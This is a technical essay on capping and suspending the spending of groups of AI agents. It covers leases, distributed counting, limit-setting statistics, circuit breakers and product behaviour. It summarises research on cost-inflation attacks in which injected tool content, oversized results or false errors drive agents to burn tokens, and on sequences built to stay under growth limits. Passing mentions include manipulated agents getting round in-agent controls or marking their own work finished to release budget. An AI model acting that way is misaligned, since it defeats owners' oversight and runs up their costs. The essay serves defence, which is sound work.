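- OpenAI has spending limits for a whole organisation.
- Anthropic has them for each workspace.
- Amazon can withdraw access to its Bedrock service when a budget reaches a threshold.

Khan considers such limits stronger than anything in the customer's software, because the customer's code can't bypass them. That is a good reason to have one, especially as protection against stolen keys. But usage can still exceed the limit if the provider checks an old total against it, and Khan doesn't give reporting delays for any of these limits.

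Khan also describes the budget tools of Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure as analogous. But the Google document that Khan cites covers budgets and budget alerts, and an alert does not stop calls by itself. For any provider limit, the owner needs to know whether it blocks calls or only sends a message, and how out of date its total may be. The owner can measure this delay by making a batch of calls with a known cost and timing how long that cost takes to appear in the total.

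### Lending parts of the budget to many machines

A shared record becomes a bottleneck when thousands of agents on many machines have to contact it before every call. If the record or the network fails, all the agents have to stop. Leases reduce both problems by allocating each machine part of the central budget for a limited time. The machine makes its own reservations from that part and contacts the central record only when it needs more money or has some to return.

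A lease is, in effect, a small, temporary version of an equal share. In the invented group, $1 leases would replace about 600 reservation requests with about 60 lease requests. The group can't overspend as long as outstanding leases and settled costs together stay within $60, even if some machines lose contact.

If 20 idle machines each hold a $1 lease when the central record has no money left to lend, the one busy machine has to stop while $20 sits unused. Smaller leases leave less money idle but require more messages, and a lease below $0.40 can't cover a single call. The central record could lend larger amounts in the morning and smaller ones as the budget runs down.

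If a machine disappears while holding a lease, it is safe to treat the lease like a call with an unknown outcome. The central record should count the whole lease as spent until the provider's records show otherwise. The lease's time limit prevents a machine that comes back hours later from spending money that has since been lent to another machine. Khan outlines such a service for agents on several machines and identifies network failures during settlement as the hard part, but leaves its full implementation and evaluation for later.

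### Counting to a limit with few messages

*Algorithms for distributed, functional monitoring* (Cormode, Muthukrishnan and Yi, 2008) studies a closely related problem. Each of *k* sites observes part of a stream of events, and a central site must raise an alarm when the combined count reaches a threshold τ. The aim is to communicate as little as possible. If every site reports every event, the number of messages grows in proportion to τ.

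The slides of *Continuous Distributed Monitoring* (2012) describe a simple improvement. The total can't reach τ unless at least one of the *k* sites has counted τ/*k* events, so each site can wait to report until it reaches that number. When one does, the central site collects the counts from all sites, subtracts their sum from τ, and starts another round with the remainder. Once the remainder is smaller than *k*, the sites report every event.

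Suppose 21 agents on separate machines share a threshold of 600 calls, which is what $60 buys at the usual price. Each machine makes 28 calls without reporting and reports on its 29th. If all the machines are equally busy, the group has made 589 calls when the first report is sent, so a single round covers nearly all of the 600.

The algorithm does much worse when one agent makes almost all the calls. Each round then uses up only about 1/*k* of the remainder, so the number of rounds can reach:

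log(τ/*k*) / log(*k*/(*k* − 1))

The number of rounds is roughly *k* × log(τ/*k*). The messages in each round are proportional to *k*, so the total is on the order of *k*² × log(τ/*k*). For the invented group, the formula gives up to 69 rounds. Each round takes 21 requests, 21 replies and 21 new quotas, so the total could exceed 4,300 messages, compared with 600 for reporting every call.

Cormode and colleagues' better method waits for more reports before it collects the counts, and it needs only about log(τ/*k*) rounds. For example, each site can send a short signal each time it counts another 1/(2*k*) of the remainder. After *k* signals, the group has used at least half the remainder, but not all of it, because the events not yet signalled add up to less than the other half. Each round therefore at least halves what is left, and the total number of messages is of the order of *k* × log(τ/*k*).

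The invented group would need five rounds of up to 84 messages, plus a report for each of the last few calls. That is about 440 messages in total, which is not much better than 600. But if the limit were 600,000 calls, the group would need only 15 rounds and about 1,300 messages. The method is therefore worthwhile for large fleets of agents that make many small calls, but not for 21 agents that review documents.

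Cormode and colleagues also consider an approximate version that may raise the alarm slightly before the threshold. If the owner accepts an alarm in the last 5% of the budget, halving the remainder five times is always enough, and the number of messages no longer depends on the budget's size.

These algorithms raise an alarm but don't reserve any money. Calls already running when the alarm sounds still add to the bill, and so do calls that start before the alarm reaches every machine. The counts must also never go down, so the machines should count settled costs, not reservations they may later release. The owner can turn the simple algorithm into a hard limit by making each machine stop at its quota until the central site replies. Each quota is then a lease, and every new round takes back what the idle machines haven't used and divides it again.

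## Choosing the limits

Once the owner has a reliable running total of the group's spending, they can choose the amount at which the group should stop. The right limit depends on how far the group can overshoot it and how much the group's normal spending varies, so a $60 budget may need a limit other than $60.

### Working out the hard limit

The owner can set the hard limit in five steps:

1. Record the group's total for each normal day, for at least two to four weeks.
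2. State the largest acceptable bill for one day.
3. Subtract the maximum overshoot. The result is the highest safe limit.
4. Estimate on how many days a year legitimate work would reach that limit.
5. If the number is too high, reduce the overshoot or accept a larger bill, and go back to step 3.

The recording period in step 1 comes from *AGENTCOST07-BP02 Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns*, guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. According to the guidance, alarms based on less data go off falsely so often that people stop trusting them. The owner should record the group's total spending as well as each agent's, because the variation in the total already reflects any tendency of the agents to spend heavily on the same days.

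In the invented example, the largest acceptable bill is $60. If the software checks only recorded costs and the record has no delay, calls in flight can add $8.40, so the hard limit has to be $51.60. With a ten-minute delay, the overshoot is $50.40 at the usual price of a call, and the limit falls to $9.60, which is unusable because a normal day costs $42. If every call cost the maximum, the overshoot would be $176.40, and no limit would be low enough. If the software reserves money before each call, the limit can be the full $60.

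For step 4, suppose that the group's daily total follows a bell curve with average *m* and standard deviation *s*. Normal work then reaches a limit *L* on this many days a year:

Days a year = 365 × (1 − Φ((*L* − *m*)/*s*))

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of days on which spending is less than *z* standard deviations above the average, which any spreadsheet can calculate. The group's average is $42. Its standard deviation is $4.58 if the agents' spending varies independently and $7.94 if the spending of any two agents has a correlation of 0.1. With independent spending, a limit of $51.60 is 9.60 / 4.58 = 2.10 standard deviations above the average. Spending exceeds that limit on about 1.8% of normal days, or seven days a year.

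| Hard limit | Method | Days a year, independent spending | Days a year, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9.60 | Late check, ten-minute delay | 365 | 365 |
| $51.60 | Late check, no delay | 7 | 41 |
| $58 | Late check, no delay, at most five calls at once | Less than 1 | 8 |
| $60 | Reservation before each call | Less than 1 | 4 |

An owner who set the limit at $51.60 and wrongly assumed independence would expect a false suspension about every two months but get one about every nine days.

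Four false suspensions a year may be too many if a court deadline depends on the document reviews, but even 41 may be tolerable if the reviews can wait until midnight. On days when legitimate work would pass $60, it does so by less than $3 on average, so the suspension delays about 27 calls. Raising the limit to about $64 would reduce false suspensions to one a year. The extra legitimate work would cost only about $9 a year, but each runaway could cost $4 more.

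### Why expensive days are more common than the curve predicts

The cost of running an agent on the same task can vary widely. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents based on eight models attempt 500 programming tasks, four times each. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same task. The most expensive tasks also varied the most in cost between runs. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files, and the additional tokens generally didn't make them more accurate.

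Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, measured the same kind of variation in 2,700 runs of one model, Kimi K3, on five programming tasks. Repeats with identical instructions and settings typically varied by a factor of 1.34. The spread in dollars grew almost in proportion to a task's average cost.

Variation of this kind multiplies costs instead of adding to them, partly because every extra turn resends a longer history. A lognormal curve describes such costs better than a bell curve because it has a long tail on the expensive side. With the same average of $42 and standard deviation of $7.94, the lognormal curve predicts eight false suspensions a year at a $60 limit, while the bell curve predicts four. At a $51.60 limit, the predictions are nearly the same, 43 for the lognormal curve and 41 for the bell curve. The shape of the tail therefore matters most for limits well above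 normal spending, where the owner has the least data.

Four weeks of records don't help much with this. Even if legitimate work passes $60 four times a year, there is a 72% chance that it won't do so in any given 28 days. A standard deviation calculated from 28 days is typically off by about 14%, which is enough to change the bell curve's estimate from four days a year to anything between two and eight. The owner should treat the first estimate as rough and correct it after a few months, using the actual number of false suspensions.

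Some expensive days can't be predicted from the curve but are known in advance. If the firm reviews a large acquisition once a quarter and the day's cost doubles to $84, either limit will stop the work. The owner can raise the limit beforehand for those days, with an end date so that the increase doesn't become permanent.

### Setting a first limit for new work

A new kind of task has no records. Smékal tested whether one 11-cent trial run could replace them. Combined with data from four other tasks, the trial predicted the new task's average cost under different instructions and settings, with a typical error of 36%. Smékal had to multiply the prediction by 1.9 to cover the actual average in 90% of cases. Using ten trial runs reduced the multiplier only to 1.7.

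If a trial predicts that a new type of review will cost $2, a limit of $3.80 is a reasonable starting point. It should probably be somewhat higher, because the 1.9× multiplier covers average costs, not unusually expensive runs. The evidence also comes from only five programming tasks and one model.

Asking the agent for an estimate works less well. When Bai and colleagues had models predict their own token use before starting, the correlation with actual use was 0.39 at best, and every model's predictions were too low overall. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked for a new estimate at each turn. They tested five models on four kinds of task, and in all 20 combinations the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60%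 of the budget.

These forecasts may still be useful for stopping a hopeless run. Lin and colleagues calculated that automatically ending each run the first time the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In runs that succeeded, 2.2% to 6.6% of the forecasts wrongly declared the task impossible. An owner could reasonably use an agent's forecast to stop a run early, but not to raise the agent's limit.

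### Limits for cycles, tasks, days and months

A $60 limit alone stops a fault only after the fault has used up the whole day's money. AWS's *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* recommends adding smaller limits for each cycle (one pass through an agent's loop), each task and each day. Software outside the agent should check these limits before each call. AWS also recommends a separate cap on tool calls, because the owner pays once for the tool and again for the tokens in its result.

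The invented group might have these limits:

| What the limit covers | Amount | Basis | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cycle | $0.40 | Maximum cost of a call | One huge prompt or answer |
| One agent, per day | $5 | Three standard deviations above $2 | A worker stuck in a loop |
| The lease review | $30 | Three standard deviations above $18 | One task that uses up the day's money |
| The group, per day | $60 | The budget | Any combination of faults in a day |
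| The group, per month | $1,400 | Just over three standard deviations above $1,260 | A small rise that lasts |

The lease review involves the coordinator and eight workers, so it normally costs $18 if each spends $2 on it. With a correlation of 0.1 between agents' spending, the standard deviation of the total is $4.02. If the review's spending runs away and stops at $30, the other 12 workers still have $30 for work that usually costs $24.

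The monthly limit catches a fault that the daily limit misses. In the earlier example, a new version of the model raised the group's spending to $58.80 a day, just below the $60 limit. At that rate, the group reaches $1,400 on the 24th day of the month. The calculation behind the $1,400 limit assumes that each day's spending is independent of the day before. Heavy days may well come in clusters, so the owner should start with $1,400 as a warning limit and make it a hard limit only if the warning rarely goes off.

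### Warnings and limits on speed

A warning is useful only if it comes before the hard limit, and standard settings don't guarantee that. AWS suggests a warning at two standard deviations above normal and a critical alert at three. With a correlation of 0.1, these are about $58 and $66 for the invented group, so the hard limit would stop the group before the critical alert went off. AWS also suggests starting with an alarm when a multi-agent workflow costs twice its historical average, but that would be $84 for this group, which is also above the hard limit.

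Lowering the warning threshold to $54 would produce about 24 warnings a year on normal days. After a warning, the group would spend its last $6 in less than 90 seconds at full pace. AWS recommends slowing agents down as they approach a limit. If the warning also held the group to four calls a minute, the $6 would last 15 minutes at the usual price per call. On a busy but legitimate day, the reviews would continue slowly instead of stopping.

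The owner can catch a fast runaway earlier by limiting how quickly the total grows. Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide to running reliable online services, covers a similar problem with failures instead of money. A service is allowed a certain number of failures each month, and engineers want to know if it is using them up too quickly. If an alarm goes off only when failures exceed 36 times the sustainable rate, a steady 35 times that rate never sets it off, yet uses up the month's allowance in 20.5 hours.

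Google suggests measuring over several periods, with an urgent alert when a service uses 2% of its monthly allowance in an hour or 5% in six hours, and a less urgent one at 10% in three days. Operators can then attend to severe faults within minutes and still notice slower ones.

The same approach works for spending. Suppose the hypothetical group never spends more than $15 in a normal hour, and the software stops it when it spends $20 in an hour. A runaway at full pace would reach $20 in less than five minutes and leave $40 of the day's budget. A runaway that spent $19 an hour would never reach the hourly limit, but the daily limit would stop it after a little over three hours.

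Choosing this limit requires hourly records. A normal day's work takes each agent only about ten minutes, so if all 21 agents start at 9:00, they could legitimately spend $42 by 9:10. An hourly limit of $20 would then stop the group every morning.

### Four limits tested together

Zhang and colleagues, whose attacks appeared earlier, also built a defence. Before each new model call, their software checks the size of the prompt, its growth since the last call, the number of tool calls and the cumulative cost. They tested three sets of values for a single session:

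| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in one turn, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth in one turn, relative to the first prompt | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
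| Tool calls in total | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cumulative cost | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The relative growth limit applies only when the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens. Exceeding either growth limit stops the session.

Growth limits catch many attacks early. A version of the growth check stopped all six recorded attacks, letting through about 5% of the attack on average. A fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens also stopped all six, but only after 26% of the attack had gone through.

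The moderate growth check triggered falsely in two of 1,050 harmless runs, or 0.19%. Both runs began with a very short prompt, which made ordinary growth look large. Google describes the same problem with services that get few requests, where one failure looks like a very high failure rate. Counting every first prompt as at least 768 tokens would remove both false triggers, but Zhang and colleagues chose that correction after seeing the results.

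The 0.19% false-suspension rate is good, but it covers only the growth check, not the whole defence. The harmless runs were also short, averaging about three turns. In a separate test of 60 workflows with eight to 12 steps each, the moderate limits on tool calls stopped all of them at the sixth turn. Zhang and colleagues then allowed more turns as long as the prompt was growing normally. The tool-call limits no longer stopped any of the 60, but the $0.10 cost limit stopped seven.

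Even a low rate of false triggers adds up across a group. If each of the 21 invented agents did one run a day, a rate of 0.19% would mean about 15 false triggers a year. It makes sense for a growth check to stop only the agent that triggered it, and to suspend the whole group only when the group exceeds a limit on its consumption.

The moderate settings would be unsuitable for the invented group. In the earlier example, a normal 20-call run exceeds 20,000 prompt tokens at the 11th call and $0.10 at the second. The growth check would miss a worker that made 40 calls instead of 20, because each call adds only 1,600 tokens. Zhang and colleagues tell organisations to work out their own values. Where limits exist at the company, application and user levels, the tightest should apply, and nobody should be able to raise a limit set at a higher level.

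An attacker who knows or guesses a limit can try to stay just below it. With a growth limit, this can work for a long time, and the many small increases add up to a large bill. A growth limit therefore needs to be paired with a cumulative cap, which limits the total however slowly it grows. Zhang and colleagues constructed six sequences that avoided the growth limit, and calculated that another of the four limits would stop each one before it cost more than $0.105. They did not test live attacks. The cap also covered only one session, so stopping an attacker who can keep starting new ones still requires a group limit.

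### Releasing money as work gets done

To avoid stopping productive runs, Zhang and colleagues tried raising the cost limit as a run made progress. Each task had ten milestones. Each run started with a $0.10 limit, which the software raised to $0.13 after seven milestones and to $0.16 after all ten, so that the agent could finish its answer. Software outside the agent checked the milestones and ignored progress reports from the model or its tools.

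Agents using Mistral Small 4 attempted 24 tasks, once with this rising limit and once with a fixed limit of $0.10. They completed 22 tasks with the rising limit and 13 with the fixed one, which interrupted nine. Average spending per run was 14% higher with the rising limit ($0.113 versus $0.099), but more runs succeeded, so each completed task cost less (about $0.12 versus $0.18).

The comparison doesn't show how much of this came from checking progress. The rising limit also let runs spend more, and runs with a fixed limit of $0.16 might have completed just as many tasks. With the check, however, a run without verified progress still stops at around $0.10.

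The order of the runs also affected the results. With the fixed limit, agents completed four of 12 tasks when it was tested first and nine of 12 when it was tested second, probably because caching had lowered the price of some input. With the rising limit, they completed 11 of 12 in either order. The rising limit's advantage could therefore be as small as two tasks in 12. Zhang and colleagues also switched off their other three limits for this trial and used tasks with exact answers that software could verify.

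The owner of the invented group could start each worker with $2.50 and release the rest of its $5 after it finishes some reviews. A worker stuck in a loop that spends $12 an hour would then stop after 12.5 minutes instead of 25. The software needs a way to check that a review is finished, such as confirming that every required field has an entry and that the cited pages exist. If workers could mark their own reviews as finished, a stuck or manipulated worker might release its own money. Releases also have to stay within the group's $60.

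### Fixed limits and limits that adapt

A fixed limit goes out of date when the amount of legitimate work changes. Suppose the firm wins a client and the group's normal spending rises by 30%, to $54.60 a day. If the standard deviation rises in proportion, the $60 limit will stop work on about 110 days a year.

An adaptive limit avoids this by following recent use. CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, can learn the normal range of a measurement and set off an alarm when a value falls outside it. AWS says it retrains as values change. According to an AWS blog post, it learns from at most two weeks of data and can't predict one-off events such as Black Friday.

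An adaptive limit can rise with a slow runaway just as it rises with increased use from a new client. AWS's *AnomalyDetectorConfiguration* describes this trade-off for the setting that controls how fast CloudWatch adapts. Faster adaptation keeps up with changing workloads, but makes CloudWatch more likely to accept a real and lasting change as normal.

Suppose the invented group's limit is always 40% above its average daily spending for the previous 14 days. The limit starts at $58.80. A fault then raises spending by 2% a day. Each day's spending is only about 16% above the recent average, so the limit rises too and spending never reaches it. Daily spending passes $60 on the 19th day, reaches $84 after five weeks and is about $250 after three months. Any steady rise of less than about 4.8% a day would also stay under the limit, and at that rate daily spending doubles every 15 days.

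Averaging over a longer period would catch slower rises, but the limit would also take longer to adjust to the new client. The owner can leave known runaways out of the average, which CloudWatch allows, so that one expensive fault doesn't raise the limit for the next. Runaways that nobody has noticed would still raise it.

The better solution is to let the warning adapt and keep the hard limit fixed. In AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, organisations at the most advanced level update their anomaly thresholds automatically from recent data and also enforce budgets. A warning that follows recent use can detect a sudden change when the day's spending is far below $60. The hard limit represents what the owner can afford, which doesn't increase when the agents use more. If the new client is worth a larger budget, the owner can raise the limit, and the frequent suspensions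 will make that decision hard to postpone. If the owner wants the hard limit to adapt too, it should be the lower of $60 and the adaptive figure.

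## Suspending a group and letting it resume

When the example group's running total reaches $60, the gateway refuses the next call, but the agents' programs keep running. Any machines they rented still accrue hourly charges, and a scheduler may be about to start another batch of work. To suspend the group, the owner has to stop all of this without losing finished work.

### Six actions and what each leaves running

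The owner can choose from six actions, listed here from mildest to most severe. None of them stops every cost.

| Action | What it does | What keeps costing money |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents down | Makes calls wait | Every call, at a lower rate |
| Refuse new agents | Stops fan-out | All existing agents |
| Refuse new calls | Blocks model and tool calls at the gateway | Calls in flight, rented machines, and calls that bypass the gateway |
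| Pause processes | Freezes the agents' programs | Calls the provider has already accepted, and the machines that hold the paused programs |
| Revoke credentials | Makes the provider reject the group's keys | Calls already accepted, and rented machines |
| Shut down machines | Ends the programs and the hourly charge | Stored files, calls already accepted, and repeating any unsaved work |

Slowing a group down is suitable when the group is busy but healthy. AWS recommends it for sustained heavy use, and recommends cutting off individual sessions that run away. If the gateway holds the invented group to four calls a minute, the group spends $24 an hour at the usual price. Legitimate work can continue at that rate, but a runaway would still use up the $60 in two and a half hours. Refusing new agents limits spending even less on its own, because the 21 existing agents can still spend $252 an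 hour.

Most suspensions should rely mainly on refusing new calls, which takes effect within one call and is easy to reverse. Pausing the programs as well stops them from retrying the refused calls and using up processor time.

Revoking credentials also stops calls that don't go through the gateway, including calls made with a stolen key. It locks out everyone else who uses the same key, so the group should have its own key. Only shutting down machines ends a $2 hourly rental, but this loses any work held only in a machine's memory.

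### The suspension sequence

These actions work best in a fixed order:

1. Mark the group as suspended in the shared record, with the time and the reason.
2. Refuse new calls from every member at the gateway.
3. Stop the creation of agents, and hold all queued and scheduled jobs.
4. Let calls in flight finish, or cancel them, and settle their costs.
5. Save each agent's work.
6. Notify the owner.

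The mark comes first because the other steps depend on it. If the gateway reads the shared record before each reservation, every member loses access at the same moment. An agent that starts later belongs to its parent's group, so it has no access either. If the owner instead stopped the agents one at a time, the coordinator could replace the first worker before the owner reached the fifth.

When the gateway refuses a call, it should notify the agent's program that the group is suspended and that it should not retry. A program that receives an ordinary error will probably treat it as a temporary fault and call again.

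Scheduled jobs are easy to forget because they aren't running when the suspension begins. *How Grove Learned to Pace Itself (After Burning Through Our API Budget)* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes an agent that ran 53 times in 13 hours as a deliberate test. The agent shared a subscription with its owner's other work, including other agents. The subscription's allowance ran out by early afternoon, but the scheduler apparently kept starting the agent. Those runs could do little without a model, but each one could have started using the allowance again as soon as it returned.

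Letting calls in progress finish is usually better than cancelling them. The 21 calls that the example group may have in progress usually cost $2.10 in total. Cancelling them halfway would save about $1 at most and waste the half already paid for. The gateway can store the results without passing them to the agents. Cancelling makes more sense if a call is producing an enormous answer or if an attack caused the suspension.

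The software should use its own records to save the work, such as the list of finished reviews and the results of each tool call. It can't ask the model for a summary, because that would take another call. Steps 4 and 5 need a deadline of perhaps two minutes, so that one stuck call doesn't delay the message to the owner. The message should give the total, the limit the group reached, the agents that spent the most and any unfinished action.

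### Why the decision must sit outside the agents

An agent that is stuck in a loop or under attack can't be relied on to stop itself. AWS keeps cost controls outside the agent so that a manipulated prompt can't get around them. Having the agent decide whether to stop also costs money, because it has to call its model to decide.

When a group is warned that it is approaching its limit, the agents' programs can tell them to finish the current document and not start another. The gateway enforces the hard limit whether or not the agents comply.

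Stopping the coordinator doesn't stop the workers, because each worker runs its own loop and makes its own calls. In the invented group, 20 busy workers would keep spending a combined $4 a minute after their coordinator stopped. If their individual $5 limits were the only limits, they could spend up to $100 within 25 minutes, with no coordinator to collect their results.

The same gap can appear in a product's billing. Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, can start coding agents in Cursor, an AI code editor. According to a reply in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*, a thread on Cursor's forum, conversations with the bot draw on its own allowance, while the coding agents it starts count against the user's regular Cursor plan. A limit on the bot's allowance therefore doesn't limit those agents. Some subscriptions combine the two allowances, according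 to IBTimes UK's *Grok Bot Users Say Limits Hit 100% Overnight*.

### Circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker automates both the stop and a cautious restart. It has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts failures or spending.
- Open: the breaker refuses every call.
- Half-open: after a waiting period, the breaker lets a few trial calls through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they fail.

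Engineers usually put breakers in front of services that can fail. When the document store in the earlier example went down, retries turned 20 pieces of work into 1,280 calls. A breaker would have opened after the first few failures and blocked further calls, then let a trial call through to test whether the store had recovered.

The trial for a spending breaker should require progress, such as one finished review at a normal cost, rather than just a completed call. A runaway agent's calls usually complete normally, so counting them as success would close the breaker and let the runaway continue.

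The trials also cost money. Suppose the hypothetical group's breaker opens at 10:05 after the group spends $20 in an hour. If the breaker then allows a trial of three calls every 30 minutes, 27 trials will run before midnight, which could cost $32.40 at the maximum price. Doubling the wait after every failed trial reduces this to four trials and $4.80.

### When the meter itself fails

If the shared record stops responding, the gateway can no longer check how much the group has spent. It can either let calls continue (failing open) or refuse them (failing closed). In the invented group, failing open for an hour could cost $252, while failing closed would only delay the document reviews, so failing closed is the better choice there. For a customer-service team, an hour without agents might cost more than the extra calls, as long as a separate limit at the provider still caps the bill.

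The leases described earlier offer a compromise. If each of the 21 agents already holds $1 of the budget, a busy agent can make seven more calls at the usual price, or about three and a half minutes of work, before it has too little left to cover another call's maximum cost. The group can keep working through a brief failure without overspending, but the leases reserve $21 of the $60.

A meter can also report the wrong total. In *High Load, and usage percentage shows 0% and does not update*, a Cursor user describes a usage page that stayed at 0% while automation that relied on that figure kept running tasks. The error was reportedly only in the display, not in the underlying data. In *Usage Limits Bug*, a reply to another user describes a known delay in Cursor's usage indicator, which can stay at 68% for days and then jump to 100%.

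Automation should therefore read the record that enforces the limit, not a display, and check that the record is still changing. If the gateway has passed 42 calls in the last minute and the recorded total hasn't moved, the meter has failed, even though it still returns a value.

### What current products do at the limit

Current products range from a complete stop to no stop at all.

When a group of agents in Docker reaches its limit, the run ends with a message that shows which setting was responsible and how much was spent. Docker doesn't offer to continue, so someone has to edit the configuration to raise the limit. Docker also records that the budget ended the run, so nobody should mistake an unfinished review for a finished one. It checks limits only between turns and says that a run can exceed its limit by at most the turn in progress. If several agents are working in parallel, the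 excess could presumably be one turn for each of them.

Snowflake runs a procedure that the administrator writes, such as one that revokes access to an agent at 100% of the monthly budget. The revocation works only if users can't reach the agent through another role. The procedure can also respond to projected spending, which partly makes up for the delay of up to eight hours. However, a forecast may not catch a sudden runaway in time.

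AWS recommends slowing agents down as they approach a limit, which it calls graduated throttling, but customers have to build this control themselves. AWS suggests using the rate limits in its API Gateway service or writing custom code.

Grok Bot may keep running after it uses up its weekly allowance. According to a reply in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*, the bot then starts drawing on the user's credits, and this is expected behaviour. Setting the limit for paid use to $0 prevents extra charges but doesn't protect the credits. The reply recommends pausing long-running bots as the meter nears 100%, which leaves the user to suspend them by hand. Another user complains in *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand* that the bot moved on to paid use without a clear warning.

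| Product or guidance | At the limit | How work resumes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | Ends the run | Someone raises the limit or starts a new session | A new session gets a new budget |
| Snowflake | Runs the administrator's procedure, such as revoking access | An administrator or a monthly procedure restores access | Delay of two to eight hours |
| AWS | Slows heavy use and cuts off runaway sessions | Depends on what the customer builds | The customer has to build it |
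| Grok Bot | Can continue on credits, then on paid use | May not stop | The weekly allowance doesn't cap consumption |

### Bounded Autonomy: stopping without a fresh budget

Chen and colleagues, whose three classes of attack appeared earlier, also built Bounded Autonomy, a defence that interrupts an agent and lets it resume without giving it a new budget. Trusted software called the host controls the agent's work from outside, and all model and tool calls pass through the host's gateway.

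Before work begins, the host divides the task into a fixed set of subtasks and records which ones depend on others. The agent can plan freely within a subtask, but it can't add subtasks or change their dependencies. The host decides when a subtask is finished, regardless of what the agent or a tool reports. It checks the business application's records, such as the status of an order, using a test that the agent can't see. If the subtask passes, the host issues a certificate that unlocks the next subtask.

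Each subtask gets one token budget, and the agent can't renew it by retrying, restarting or changing its name. Chen and colleagues base the budget on harmless runs. They first work out how many tokens a past run would have needed under a system that reserves the maximum cost of each call:

Tokens needed = the larger of (a) the run's total cost and (b) the highest value, over all its calls, of the cost so far plus the next call's reservation

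The same rule applies to dollar budgets. If a worker in the hypothetical group makes 20 calls at $0.10 each, it spends $2. But it needs a budget of $2.30, because before the last call it has already spent $1.90 and must reserve another $0.40.

Chen and colleagues take the largest need among each task's subtasks and find the 95th percentile across tasks. They correct this figure using tasks left out of the calculation, and add 2%. If the first call's reservation is larger than the corrected figure, they start from the reservation instead. The result is an estimate from past runs and is not guaranteed to be enough for new tasks. It is also the same for every subtask in a domain unless the first call is unusually large, so easy subtasks probably get more than they need.

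The host sets aside 10% of the run's total tokens as a recovery pool. If a subtask exhausts its budget, repeats calls without progress or has a temporary fault, the host freezes it and may try to recover it with tokens from the pool. All subtasks share the pool and a maximum of three recovery attempts, and only one attempt can run at a time. Nothing refills the pool, even after a successful recovery.

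Before each attempt, the host settles outstanding costs and checks which actions took place. It keeps successful actions and may retry those that never happened. If it can't tell whether an action happened, it doesn't repeat it. The host then gives the agent a new context built from verified facts, without the suspicious tool results that may have caused the trouble.

#### What the tests found

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents use tools in settings such as airlines, shops and banks. They used two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agents had the same list of subtasks but no certificates, subtask budgets or recovery.

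Without an attack, the defence made little difference. Qwen agents completed 76% of tasks with or without it. DeepSeek agents completed 86% with it and 83% without it, a difference of about four tasks. Overall token use changed by less than 2% with either model.

The next table gives the results for Qwen at the highest strength of each attack.

| Attack | Tokens without defence | Tokens with defence | Effect of defence on success rate |
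|---|---|---|---|
| Useless content that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | Down 14 points |
| One oversized tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | Down 3 points |
| Repeated false errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | Up 5 points |

The defence worked best against oversized results, where it cut token use by 77%. Against useless content, it cut token use by 23%, but it did so by letting the attacker interrupt more of the work, and the success rate fell from 57% to 43%, a loss of about 18 tasks.

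The test with false errors provides little evidence about endless loops, because the attack injected at most four errors per task and even the undefended agents used only 22% more tokens than normal. The results with DeepSeek were similar. The defense cut token use under the largest tool result from about 720,000 to 186,000. At the highest strength of all three attacks, the defended agents completed fewer tasks than the undefended ones.

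Chen and colleagues also switched off recovery to measure how much it contributed. These results, again for Qwen, combine all attack strengths.

| Attack | Success with recovery | Success without recovery | Interrupted subtasks recovered | Share of pool used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useless content | 58% | 21% | 77% | 39% |
| Oversized result | 64% | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| False errors | 55% | 31% | 59% | 32% |

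Without recovery, the defence would have caused the task to fail in most attacks. This is strong evidence that a system for stopping agents also needs a way to resume their work. It doesn't show that every part of the recovery method is necessary, because Chen and colleagues didn't test a version that only gave interrupted agents the same extra tokens.

#### What has to be trusted

A run is guaranteed to stay within its total only if the host, the gateway and the business records are all sound, and the agent cannot reach the model or the tools except through the gateway. As with Khan's library, the guarantee also depends on the provider's output limit and usage reports. If a call exceeds its reservation, the gateway ends the run, and the guarantee no longer applies.

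Someone also has to define the subtasks and the test for each one in advance. This is practical for a refund, because the order record shows whether it went through. It is harder for a document review, because software can check that every field is filled in but not that the legal judgement is right.

The tests had one agent per task, so they don't show how the method works when many agents compete for the same pool. But the rules would be simple to copy. The owner of the invented group could set aside $54 for ordinary work and $6 for recovery, and limit the 21 agents to a combined three recovery attempts a day.

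### When suspension itself denies service

The main objection to suspending a whole group is that one faulty agent, or an attacker, can stop 20 healthy agents. A suspension can also interrupt an agent partway through a transaction. Both problems have remedies, but the remedies have drawbacks.

One remedy is to quarantine a single branch, meaning one agent and all its descendants. When worker 7 in the example group reaches its $5 limit, the gateway can refuse calls from worker 7 and its descendants while the other agents continue, but any agent waiting for worker 7's results may also have to stop.

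Quarantine also fails if the same fault affects many branches. If a malicious document reached ten workers and each spent $5, they would spend $50 in total. The other 11 agents normally need $22, so the group would reach its $60 limit and stop anyway.

The owner can also reserve part of the budget for essential work. With a $6 reserve, other work in the invented group has to stop at $54. If none of the normal $42 of spending is essential and the agents' spending has a correlation of 0.1, ordinary work would reach that limit on about 24 days a year, compared with four days at $60. Agents must not be able to label their own work as essential, because a runaway could then spend the reserve too.

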